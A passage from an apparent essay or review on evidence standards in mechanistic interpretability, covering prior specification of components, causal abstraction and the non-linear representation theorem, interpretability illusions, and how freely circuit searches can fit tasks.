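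The correction makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose that one head matters, that its average effect is three times the standard error, and that the errors are normally distributed. It would pass an ordinary two-sided test about 85% of the time, but the corrected test only about 28% of the time. A researcher who already had good reason to suspect that head would do much better to name it and skip the search. A researcher who named a head at random would have a 1 in 144 chance of choosing the right one.

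Another remedy is for the researcher to search one sample of prompts freely, then test what she found on a fresh sample. How well this works depends on how many heads she tests on the second sample.

| Procedure, if all 144 heads are useless | Chance of crediting at least one |
|---|---|
| Name one head and test it | 5% |
| Test every head and credit all that pass | 99.9% |
| Test every head with a Bonferroni correction | At most 5% |
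| Retest every head that passed on fresh prompts, without correction | About 30% |
| Retest only the strongest head on fresh prompts | 5% |
| Retest every head that passed, correcting for their number | At most 5% |

The figures of 99.9% and 30% assume independent tests. New prompts are easy to produce, so retesting a network is much easier than repeating a brain-scanning experiment. But prompts that reuse the same 15 templates with different names guard only against results that depend on the original names. A head that matters because of some quirk of the templates will pass the new test too.

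Neufeld and colleagues prefer methods whose guarantee holds no matter which candidate wins. The Bonferroni correction lacks this property. In another simulation, one candidate had a true score of 4 and the rest had a true score of 0. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true score 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. An analyst who picked the wrong candidate was therefore more likely to misjudge its score as well. One alternative is to calculate how large a score to expect given that the candidate won, which removes the advantage of winning. Another is to use separate data for selection and testing.

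Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't require researchers to name a region first either. They accept selective analysis whenever the result would be independent of the selection if there were no real effect. They also praise whole-brain mapping, which involves no selection because it reports every location in the same way and corrects for the number of tests. The equivalent for a network is a scan that reports the effect of all 144 heads.

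An advocate of prior naming could defend the requirement by pointing out that a researcher who uses fresh data knows which head she is testing before she runs the second test. But this changes the meaning of "beforehand". The original argument required a name before the analysis that found the component, whereas the revised version requires one only before a later test and so allows any amount of searching first. Even the revised version is too strong, because a Bonferroni correction needs no second test. The premises support a weaker requirement, that researchers judge the evidence for a component in light of how they chose it.

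Empirical scientists similarly distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) say that confirmatory work requires a hypothesis stated in advance and data other than those that suggested it. They consider both kinds of research essential, since the hypotheses usually come from exploration. The statistician John Tukey, whom Neufeld and colleagues quote, asked of a science that only tested existing hypotheses, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" Lange, Wilcke and colleagues object to researchers presenting exploratory results as confirmatory.

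If researchers name the right components in advance, their success suggests that they have a reliable way of choosing them, and neither correction nor fresh data can supply that evidence. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined one person who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and another who watches the same tosses and then recites them. Both predict heads for the hundredth. The first person deserves far more trust, because 99 lucky guesses are so improbable that she must have a reliable method. A critic pointed out that the difference disappears if the tosses simply alternate between heads and tails, since the pattern is then obvious to both.

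There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144, so anyone who named the whole IOI circuit before analysing the network would have shown that they understood something about how such networks form. This would be evidence for their general theory as well as for the claim about this circuit. Most attributions are not based on such a theory and can be true without one.

Naming components first also has a disadvantage. Dellsén argues that scientists have less reason to tamper with data to suit a hypothesis if they built the hypothesis to fit those data. Fraud is not the main concern when anyone can download the network's weights, but a researcher who has publicly committed to a head has a reason to try different metrics and ablations until it passes. The IOI circuit's score changed greatly when other researchers used a different ablation. Registering a component's name therefore gives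 little protection unless the researcher also fixes the metric and ablation in advance.

### Networks trained first and understood afterwards

A separate, non-statistical argument against naming components first concerns the order in which anyone could come to understand a trained network.

Cognitive scientists traditionally began with a theory of the task. David Marr, who studied vision, first asked what a visual system has to compute, then what representations and procedures would compute it, and finally how the brain might carry them out. Clark, in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), calls such a theory a "competence model", which describes how to solve a problem but leaves open the details of the processing. Connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple neuron-like units, did not need one to start. They trained a network on examples and only then studied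 how it solved the problem. Clark calls this reversal "explanatory inversion".

His standard example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to pronounce English. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) also uses this task to illustrate how networks represent information. NETtalk read seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden units between its input and output, and their connections started with random weights, so nobody had given any unit a role.

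After training their network, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden units' activity for each of 79 letter-sound pairings, such as the "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "city". An algorithm then arranged the pairings into a tree by how similar their activity was. The vowels fell on one main branch and the consonants on the other. When networks started from different random weights, individual units played different roles but the trees were similar, so a researcher who had to name a unit before the analysis would have been looking for the wrong kind of component.

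NETtalk is a fair example of evidence that was found afterwards but could still have turned out differently. A clustering algorithm will make a tree out of any numbers, even random ones, so the tree alone is weak evidence. Its agreement with phonetics is stronger evidence, because the algorithm had no information about which sounds were vowels. The analysis still depended on human categories, since the researchers chose the 79 pairings before they averaged anything. The clustering also does not show that the network *uses* the distinction between vowels and consonants when it pronounces a word. To test that, the researchers would have had to intervene on the activity.

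Philosophers who study mechanisms describe discovery in biology in much the same way. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) writes that biologists begin with a phenomenon and use two strategies analysed by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson. Decomposition breaks the phenomenon into simpler operations or the system into parts, and localization assigns the operations to the parts. Scientists start with a provisional list of parts and revise it as they learn more. They often infer that a part exists from what it does, long before they can observe it directly. Requiring scientists to specify the parts before the analysis would exclude much of this work.

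In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) apply this account to a group of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and his colleagues found these neurons by generating images that strongly activated them. After testing the neurons on artificial curves with different colours and fills, they rejected the rival explanation that the neurons recognised a limited set of curved objects. They then followed the connections back to the input and described a circuit of about 50,000 parameters across five layers. Finally, one of them used the description to write the weights of a new circuit by hand, and found that it responded to images much like the original.

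Nobody specified this circuit in advance, but Kästner and Crook consider the handmade copy a severe test in Mayo's sense. A badly mistaken description would probably have produced a circuit that behaved differently. The copy shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce the responses. It is weaker evidence that the original does nothing else, because two circuits can respond alike to the images tested but work differently inside.

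Another objection is that a list of candidates drawn up in advance may not contain the right parts, since neurons and attention heads may not be meaningful units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues question whether a network has one true set of parts in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one level is real. Similarly, the most useful way to divide a network may depend on whether the aim is to control its outputs or to detect deception. If so, naming a component first means choosing a level of description before knowing which one suits the question.

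In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) act on this concern by letting an optimiser choose the parts. They say they start without "strong presuppositions" about what a mechanism is. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, splits each of a network's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the original. It looks for pieces such that, on any one input, all but a few can be removed in any combination without changing the output much. To enforce this, an adversarial procedure searches during training for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

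In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces the method found in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. A computation spread over several heads does not appear on a list of 144 separate heads, so a researcher working from that list could name one head, find that it had some effect, and miss the component she was looking for. Correcting for 144 tests would not help her, because the correction assumes the list is right.

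Bushnaq and colleagues' new method also relies on prior commitments. They assume that a network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, and they decide in advance what counts as simple. They also train the pieces to survive adversarial removals, so the pieces' survival is partly a result of that training. Better evidence comes from using the pieces for something else. They edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected. The edit could have failed, even though an optimiser had picked out the pieces and nobody had named them beforehand.

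None of these authors rejects the premise that evidence for a claim must come from a test the claim could have failed. Doing the analysis first gives researchers a reason to postpone naming a component, and it also makes later tests more important, because the first analysis was so unconstrained.

### Whether a cause needs its own description

The demand for prior specification may also rest on the idea that a cause is supposed to be distinct from its effect. If a researcher can describe a component only as "whatever produces this behaviour", her claim that it produces the behaviour adds no information. Molière mocked this kind of explanation with a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

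Scientists can use an effect to find a cause without using it to define the cause, so the mechanist account doesn't deserve the same mockery, even though Rabiza lists the phenomena that mechanisms produce among the things that identify them. The philosopher Donald Davidson observed that whether one event causes another doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivial, but if that cause was a short circuit in the kitchen, "the short circuit caused the fire" is informative, though it is about the same events. An investigator needs to identify the cause as a short circuit, but she doesn't need to have that description before the fire.

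Attention heads have a second description from the start. "Head 9.9" gives a location in the network and picks out particular weights, and neither depends on any experiment with names. Patching head 9.9 could therefore have changed nothing. The head could be identified before the analysis, though no one knew it was the one to look at. A feature direction or a piece of a weight matrix cannot be identified this way until some method finds it. Once found, it is a definite list of numbers, which other researchers can apply to new inputs without knowing how it was found.

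The requirement is therefore that a component be specified independently of the results used to test it, and timing matters only because it can protect that independence. Suppose a team defines "the deception component" as the direction whose removal most reduces lying on a given set of prompts, and recalculates the direction for each new set. Removing it will reduce lying every time, as long as some direction has that effect on each set. Even if the team published its definition years in advance, no single direction has passed more than one test. If the team instead kept the direction from the first set and removed it on the others, lying might not decrease, so the claim could fail.

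A component's location also gives little information about what the component does. Knowing the location lets someone test whether head 9.9 matters on new sentences, but doesn't suggest what else the head should do. The description "this head copies whichever name it attends to" is less precise about location, but it implies what the head would write if it attended to a name in a sentence unrelated to indirect objects. Wang and colleagues arrived at that description after the scan, and then checked one of its consequences.

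Descriptions of components can also be too rich. If a researcher may choose any function of the activations as her alignment map, the function itself can carry out the computation that she then credits to the network. Identifying a head by its layer and index doesn't allow this. Even if she writes down the algorithm in advance, fixes the map on one set of inputs and tests it on another, she may still be crediting the network with work done by the map.

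## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

Philosophers of mind have long worried about mappings with too few limits. Suppose a physical system counts as running a program whenever someone can pair its states with the program's states in the right order. If there are no limits on how to choose the pairs, almost any system runs almost any program. A theorem from 2025 showed that a leading theory of interpretability has the same weakness.

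### Rocks that run programs

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument before criticising it. Suppose we want to match a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 to a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside radiation and gravity keep altering it. Let s₁ be its condition in the first minute, s₂ its condition in the second, and so on up to s₇. If we define *a* as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* over the seven minutes, as the machine requires. The same method works for any other finite-state automaton.

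Searle (1990) similarly argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of a word processor. Shagrir (2012) writes in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that such arguments threaten to make computational theories of the mind trivial.

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping only records what happened on one occasion. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go into *b* whenever it was in *a*, however it got there. A slightly different breeze at 12:03 might have put it in another state. The rock would also need to reflect the transitions that the machine did not make on that occasion. If the rule is that D follows C, the rock must have a state for C that would lead to one for D.

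But Chalmers shows that these demands are easy to meet. A system needs only a clock, which reliably moves through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new sequence of states, which can stand for the states of the machine that the actual run never reached. He therefore considers a different class of machine, the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of separate values. Each value must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the values do, which is a much harder standard for a rock to meet.

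Some philosophers, including Bishop in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reject appeals to what would have happened. Interpretability researchers can hardly avoid such appeals, because patching an activation puts a network into a state it would not have entered by itself.

### Causal abstraction and the search for a map

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm, and it includes requirements like Chalmers's. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe the algorithms it is used to find as "faithful simplifications" of a network's details.

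A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The network receives four items and has to decide whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers are the same. One algorithm for the task stores the first answer in a variable B₁ and the second in B₂, then compares them. A researcher can intervene on this algorithm by setting B₂ to "match" regardless of the items. If a network implements the algorithm, she should be able to produce the same effect by changing something inside the network.

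The formal definition uses two translations. One, τ, converts states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

τ(state of the network after *i*) = state of the algorithm after ω(*i*)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must therefore give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

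The simplest translation would give each variable its own neurons, but trained networks tend to spread information across many neurons at once. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, to re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable. The map must be invertible, so that they can convert altered coordinates back into activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a way of learning φ:

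1. Write down an algorithm. Choose one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the coordinates that will stand for the variable.
2. Start with an untrained φ. In the original method, φ is a rotation.
3. Take two inputs, called the base and the source. Run the network on both as far as the chosen layer, and convert both sets of activations with φ.
4. Overwrite the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its run.
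5. Make the same swap in the algorithm by giving the variable the value it has on the source input, and note the output.
6. Adjust φ so that the network's output is more likely to match the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. After many such pairs, measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

For example, suppose the first pair matches in the base input but the second does not, so the correct answer is "no". In the source input, the second pair matches. Replacing the base value of B₂ with the source value changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". If φ correctly locates B₂ in the network, the same swap there should change the network's answer to "yes" too.

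### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Most researchers have used linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They prove that an algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of a network, under the kind of swaps that DAS uses, whenever five conditions hold:

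1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations leads to that answer.
4. The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

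The theorem covers only algorithms that solve the same task as the network. It shows that a network that adds can be matched to every method of adding that fits inside it, but it does not extend to methods of multiplying.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition. The third can fail in theory because a language model's output layer may be too narrow to make every token the top choice. In practice, models seem able to produce every token.

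A toy case illustrates the idea of the proof. The input is two bits, *a* and *b*, and the correct answer is "yes" if they are equal. The network has a layer with two activations and works like a lookup table, with no separate record of *a*. We want to match it to an algorithm that stores *a* in a variable V and then compares V with *b*.

We number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4, and let φ convert the activations for input *n* into the coordinates (*n*, *n*). The first coordinate stands for V, where 1 or 2 means V = 0 and 3 or 4 means V = 1. The second coordinate is spare and records the base input. With 00 as the base, we swap in the first coordinate from each possible source.

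| Source | Coordinates after the swap | V, from the source | *b*, from the base | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 01 | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 10 | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | no |
| 11 | (4, 1) | 1 | 0 | no |

Input 00 has the coordinates (1, 1), and the network already answers "yes" for it. But no input produces (2, 1), (3, 1) or (4, 1), so we can choose which activations they convert back into. For (3, 1) the algorithm's answer is "no", so we choose some unused activations from which the network answers "no". We treat all twelve such combinations across the four bases in the same way. Every swap now has the effect the algorithm predicts, so the IIA is 100%.

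The argument uses all five conditions. The second lets us give every input its own number, and the third guarantees that suitable activations exist for each answer. Because the inputs are countable, there are always enough unused activations. The spare coordinate preserves the rest of the base input, and the fifth condition covers cases like (1, 1), in which the swap changes nothing.

The network still has no separate record of *a*. We worked out the algorithm's output for each swap ourselves and wrote it into the map. We could not have done this with a rotation, because a rotation in two dimensions has a single adjustable angle, which fixes the results of all twelve swaps at once.

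Specifying an algorithm and a location in advance would not have helped either. We chose the algorithm, the variable, the layer and the coordinate before we built the map φ. The theorem applies however early a researcher registers these choices, because it relies only on the freedom to choose φ.

### Matching networks that cannot do the task

A map can exist in theory and still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether the maps could be learned in practice. They first trained a small network, with three layers of 16 activations, on the hierarchical equality task, and it got over 99% of answers right. With linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that those variables are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent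 evidence about where the variables are.

They then tried the same algorithm on a version of the network with random weights. Their most complex map was a ten-layer network, which had more layers than the network it was applied to. In the best of five attempts, it reached an IIA of over 80%, when guessing would give about 50%.

The results were more extreme for language models. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task, using an algorithm with one variable, which records which of the two names is repeated. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. After training, only the 160M and 410M models could do the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with the 31M and 70M models too. Those two scored lower after training than before it, which is strange for a measure of whether a model has learned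 an algorithm. The researchers suggest that small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for a map to extract the information it needs.

In another experiment, researchers trained a network to use a known algorithm. Given three pairs of items, the network had to answer "yes" if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One method is to check whether the first and second pairs both match, check whether the second and third both match, and answer "yes" if either is true. Another is to check whether the first or third pair matches, then combine that result with whether the second does. The researchers trained the network to use the first method in its second layer. With linear maps, the IIA in that layer was perfect for the first method and about 75% for the other. With non-linear maps the difference almost vanished,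 so IIA no longer distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one.

### Where the matching fails

The theorem does not cover the random networks or the two small Pythia models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Strictly speaking, the algorithm is not an abstraction of those models, since their answers differ from its answers without any intervention. IIA does not detect this because it scores a network only after a swap, when the map can already have put the network in a state that leads to the right answer. Checking first whether the model could do the task would rule out these matches, but it would not have helped with the three pairs of items, where the network did solve the task.

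Non-linear maps also failed on one algorithm for the hierarchical equality task. This algorithm stores a copy of the first item and computes the answer from it and the other three. Its IIA stayed around 50% for every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. The network's activations seemed to preserve the identity of the first item, but inputs with the same values of B₁ and B₂ had activations too close together to separate easily. A non-linear map of a given size can therefore fail, and the test is trivially satisfiable only when the class of maps is unlimited.

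The IIA of linear maps tracked the models' performance more closely. The 410M model began to learn the IOI task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, while a linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The researchers admit that this inclines them to think the model represents the variable linearly, but say they cannot formally justify the inference. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned some of the task itself.

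The most useful result for the question of prior specification comes from an additional experiment on names. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the map's training data. When the researchers tested the 410M model on entirely different names, they could not find a non-linear map that worked for the version with random weights. For the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently depended on particular names, much as our toy map depended on a numbered list of inputs. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one without restricting the maps to linear ones, although the experiment covered only one model and one task and did not try a rival algorithm.

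### Implementation and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, see the theorem as an even stronger version of the old triviality arguments, but they do not try to block it. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some invertible map, even a contrived one, makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network.

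Their reason is that, on a popular philosophical account, explaining something causally means saying what one could change to control it. The proof meets this standard because it shows how to alter the network so that one of the algorithm's variables changes and the others stay the same. They compare the proof with theorems, usually seen as good news, which show that any agent that does a certain task well must have a certain internal structure.

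Geiger and colleagues add that some of these interventions may be too complex to carry out, and that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in networks with several layers. This seems inconsistent with the nearly perfect scores in all three layers of the small network and in the Pythia models. Training a map did sometimes go badly. Sutter and colleagues found no alignment for one of five separately trained copies of the 410M model, and with the smallest model the training loss stalled for about 2,000 steps before suddenly falling. But they had not tuned the training much, and a better optimiser might well solve such problems.

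Geiger and colleagues have a better argument about new inputs. They consider two circuits for the hierarchical equality task, in a version where the first pair of items are shapes and the second pair are faces. The first circuit computes whether the shapes match (B₁) and whether the faces match (B₂), then compares the two results. The second computes whether the shapes match (D₁), then computes the final answer (D₂) directly from all four items. The second circuit doesn't separately record whether the faces match, but B₂ can still be recovered from it, because the faces match exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. A map that converts (D₁, D₂) into (D₁, whether D₁ = D₂) therefore turns the second circuit into the first. The corresponding interventions are awkward, because to set B₁ to "match" without disturbing B₂, a researcher has to fix D₁ and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the faces.

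Geiger and colleagues think little more is needed to explain only how a system answers this exact set of questions. But suppose a child who can do the task with faces now sees arrows that point up or down. If she uses the first circuit, she needs only to judge whether the arrows match and put the result in place of B₂. The second circuit has no such place for the result, so her success with faces gives us much less reason to expect success with arrows. They conclude that to predict what a system will do with new inputs, we need maps that pick out parts "native to how the system works". They suggest this may be a reason to prefer linear maps, and cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with such maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks.

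This is a good answer to the question of what "implements" means, but it doesn't solve most of the problem for attribution. A researcher who credits a component with a behaviour normally wants to explain more than the prompts she has tried, so she needs the stricter kind of map. Nobody has a precise definition of "native". Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and linearity may not always be right even for artificial networks. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, but small recurrent networks do have such variables. When researchers trained some to repeat sequences of symbols, the networks encoded each symbol's identity in the direction of the activations and its position in the sequence in their magnitude.

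### Whether linear maps are enough

Even the simplest map can credit the wrong component. A network might have two inputs, X₁ and X₂, which are either both 0 or both 1. It copies X₁ to an intermediate unit and from there to the output, and it copies X₂ to a unit with no connection to the output. A researcher proposes an algorithm with one input, one intermediate value and one output. She matches the input to X₂ and the intermediate value to the unit that copies X₁. Each variable corresponds to a single unit or input, so the map does no computing. Whenever she intervenes on the intermediate value, the output changes as she predicts. But X₂ has no effect on the output, and if someone sets X₁ to 1 and X₂ to 0, her algorithm predicts 0 while the network produces 1.

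She could protect the claim by adding the condition that the two inputs are equal. Her predictions would then be correct, but she would still be naming the wrong cause. This puzzle arises because two things always occur together in the inputs, and it does not depend on a flexible map.

Rotations have a different problem. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping activations along a direction can create an "interpretability illusion", where the behaviour changes by a route the network does not normally use. They gave examples from language models, including one on the IOI task.

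A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let *f* be a feature with the value +1 or −1, and suppose that the network's job is to output its sign. It has a working route that contributes *f* to the final score. Elsewhere it has two activations, *u* and *v*. The first always equals *f*, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to *v*, but on every ordinary input *v* is zero. The output is the sign of

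score = *f* + 2*v*

Swapping *u* between two inputs has no effect because nothing later in the network uses it, and swapping *v* has no effect because it is zero for both inputs. Suppose a researcher rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees and swaps the direction halfway between *u* and *v*. With a base of *f* = −1 and a source of *f* = +1, the activations (*u*, *v*) in the base change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The score becomes −1 + 2 = 1, and the output flips to match the source. The reverse swap also works, so the IIA is 100% with a linear map and a single dimension.

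Yet these two activations do not contribute to the network's ordinary behaviour. If the researcher sets both to their average of zero, every output stays the same. Ablating only the diagonal direction would mislead her again, because it would change *v* as well as *u* and bring the score to zero on every input, as if she had removed the component responsible.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop DAS, replied. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the example, the diagonal direction is a cause if a cause is anything a researcher can set to control the output, but not if a cause has to be something through which the network produces the output in an ordinary run.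 Attributions of behaviour usually claim the second kind of cause, so a successful swap is not enough to establish them. Lin and Liu pointed out the same problem with activation patching, which can activate a pathway that is normally dormant.

Linear maps become more flexible as networks grow, so they too can overfit in a large network. A rotation of *d* activations has *d*(*d* − 1)/2 adjustable angles, which is one for the two activations in the toy case, 120 for a layer of 16, and 523,776 for a layer of 1,024.

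### The class of maps or the component

The theorem no longer applies once a researcher fixes the component completely, which for a direction or a set of coordinates means fixing every number in φ. She then has nothing left to adjust, so the result of a swap can contradict her hypothesis. She can fix φ partway through the analysis, learning it on one set of inputs and freezing it before testing it on inputs with different names or a different sentence structure. The new inputs should differ in whatever the map might have memorised, since the maps for random Pythia models passed on new sentences and failed only on new names.

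Fixing the class of maps is a smaller commitment, and whether it is enough depends on the class. A researcher could announce either "rotations" or "invertible networks with ten layers" in advance, but the second class can fit networks that have learned nothing, however early she announces it. To test whether a class is too flexible, she can run the search on a network with random weights as a null comparison, and repeat it with a rival algorithm that solves the same task. These results also give a baseline for judging the score. In the experiment with three pairs of items, the wrong algorithm had an IIA of about 75% with linear maps, so 80% for a favoured algorithm would have been weak evidence on its own.

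None of this would reveal the diagonal direction or the irrelevant input X₂. A researcher has to ablate the whole site to detect the diagonal direction, and she needs inputs on which X₁ and X₂ differ to detect the irrelevant input. She can plan both tests without knowing which component she will credit.

The theorem therefore supports limiting the map, but it does not require anyone to name the component before looking for it. The limits have to stay in place once the results come in. A researcher who switches to a non-linear map after a linear one scores badly needs to run the comparisons again, because the linear results do not show how easily the larger class of maps would fit a random network.

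## Whether a working circuit can always be found

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues depends on the freedom to choose a map. A circuit search uses no map, but it chooses among an enormous number of subgraphs, and that freedom might also guarantee that it finds one that does the task. If so, we would learn little about the network from finding one.

### Counting the choices

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a subgraph of GPT-2 small that does the IOI task perfectly with 1,158 edges. The full model has 32,491 edges in their graph, which counts the query, key and value inputs of each attention head separately. There are about 2⁷²⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,158 of them, so the search has about 7,200 bits of freedom, where one bit is a single yes-or-no decision. Each prompt tests only which of two names gets the higher score, so 1,000 prompts supply at most 1,000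 bits of constraint.

Suppose every subgraph answered each of 1,000 prompts at random, with an independent 50% chance of being right. Any given subgraph would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of a perfect score, but with 2⁷²⁰⁰ candidates, about 2⁶²⁰⁰ of them would get one. There are so few very small subgraphs that probably none of them would.

| Edges kept | Bits of freedom | Coin-flippers expected to get all 1,000 prompts right |
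|---|---|---|
| 1,158 | about 7,200 | 2⁶²⁰⁰ |
| 11 | about 140 | 2⁻⁸⁶⁰ |
| 3 | about 42 | 2⁻⁹⁵⁸ |

The answers of real subgraphs are not independent coin flips. Two subgraphs that share most of their edges will tend to give the same answers, and one that lacks something essential may always answer with the name mentioned first. The calculation therefore cannot show that a perfect subgraph exists. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers to 1,000 prompts, so counting alone proves that at least one pattern belongs to 2⁶²⁰⁰ or more subgraphs, but that pattern need not be the correct one.

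The calculation shows why sparsity and the number of prompts have to be judged together. A high score on 1,000 prompts is much better evidence for a subgraph of three edges than for one of 1,158, because the search had far less room to fit the prompts with three. To rule out the possibility that the larger subgraph is guessing at random, a researcher would need well over 7,200 prompts in the search, or a fresh set afterwards, on which a random guesser would fall back to 50%. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), which introduced the search method DiscoGP, takes the second approach, selecting the circuit with the best accuracy on a validation set and reporting its accuracy on a separate test set.

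Requiring the subgraph to match more of the model's output on each prompt also leaves less freedom in which circuit is found. Chen and colleagues ran another method, Edge Pruning, several times on the IOI task. When the subgraph only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, the two least similar results shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. Some of the extra overlap may come from edges that have nothing to do with choosing a name, since the subgraph also has to reproduce the model's other predictions.

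### Subnetworks of untrained networks

Testing a circuit on new prompts exposes one that guesses at random, but not one that works only because the search built a solution the network did not have. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) shows that a search can do this. The researchers gave image classifiers random weights and, without changing them, searched for a good subset to keep. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of these subnetworks approached that of a trained network as the random networks grew wider and deeper.

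Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, got a similar result for translation. They made all the layers of a transformer from one random weight matrix by keeping a different subset of its weights in each layer. This transformer scored 29.45 BLEU on a standard translation benchmark. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. When they added word embeddings from a trained model, the score rose to 34.14, which is 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

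In these experiments the search took the place of training, because choosing which weights to delete is another way to fit a function. The subnetwork can classify photographs it has never processed, so a test set won't reveal that the ability came from the search rather than from the original random network. This is easy to detect when the intact network fails at the task, but GPT-2 small does the IOI task well, so a subgraph that also does it well might or might not be the part responsible.

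Both searches decided about each weight separately, which gave them much more freedom than a circuit search has. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights but only 32,491 edges, and each choice about an edge keeps or drops a whole block of computation. The results therefore do not show that an IOI circuit could be found in a randomised GPT-2 small, but they do show that a subnetwork's accuracy in isolation, even on new data, is not enough to establish how the intact network works.

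### Exhaustive counts in small networks

Méloux and colleagues avoided having to search for circuits by using networks small enough to test every subgraph. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each subgraph with everything else removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could stand for each algorithm's variables. They found 159 assignments that fit perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

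Eighty-five explanations is a lot for one tiny network, but it is a small share of the candidates. The network has 10,647 subgraphs in which every edge lies on a path from an input to the output, and fewer than 1% of them passed. Random guessing would get all four combinations of inputs right about 6% of the time (one in 16). The subgraphs passed less often than that because most were broken in a systematic way.

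The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for placements rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading. The true numbers are higher, because in these larger experiments the team tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because less of the network was unused.

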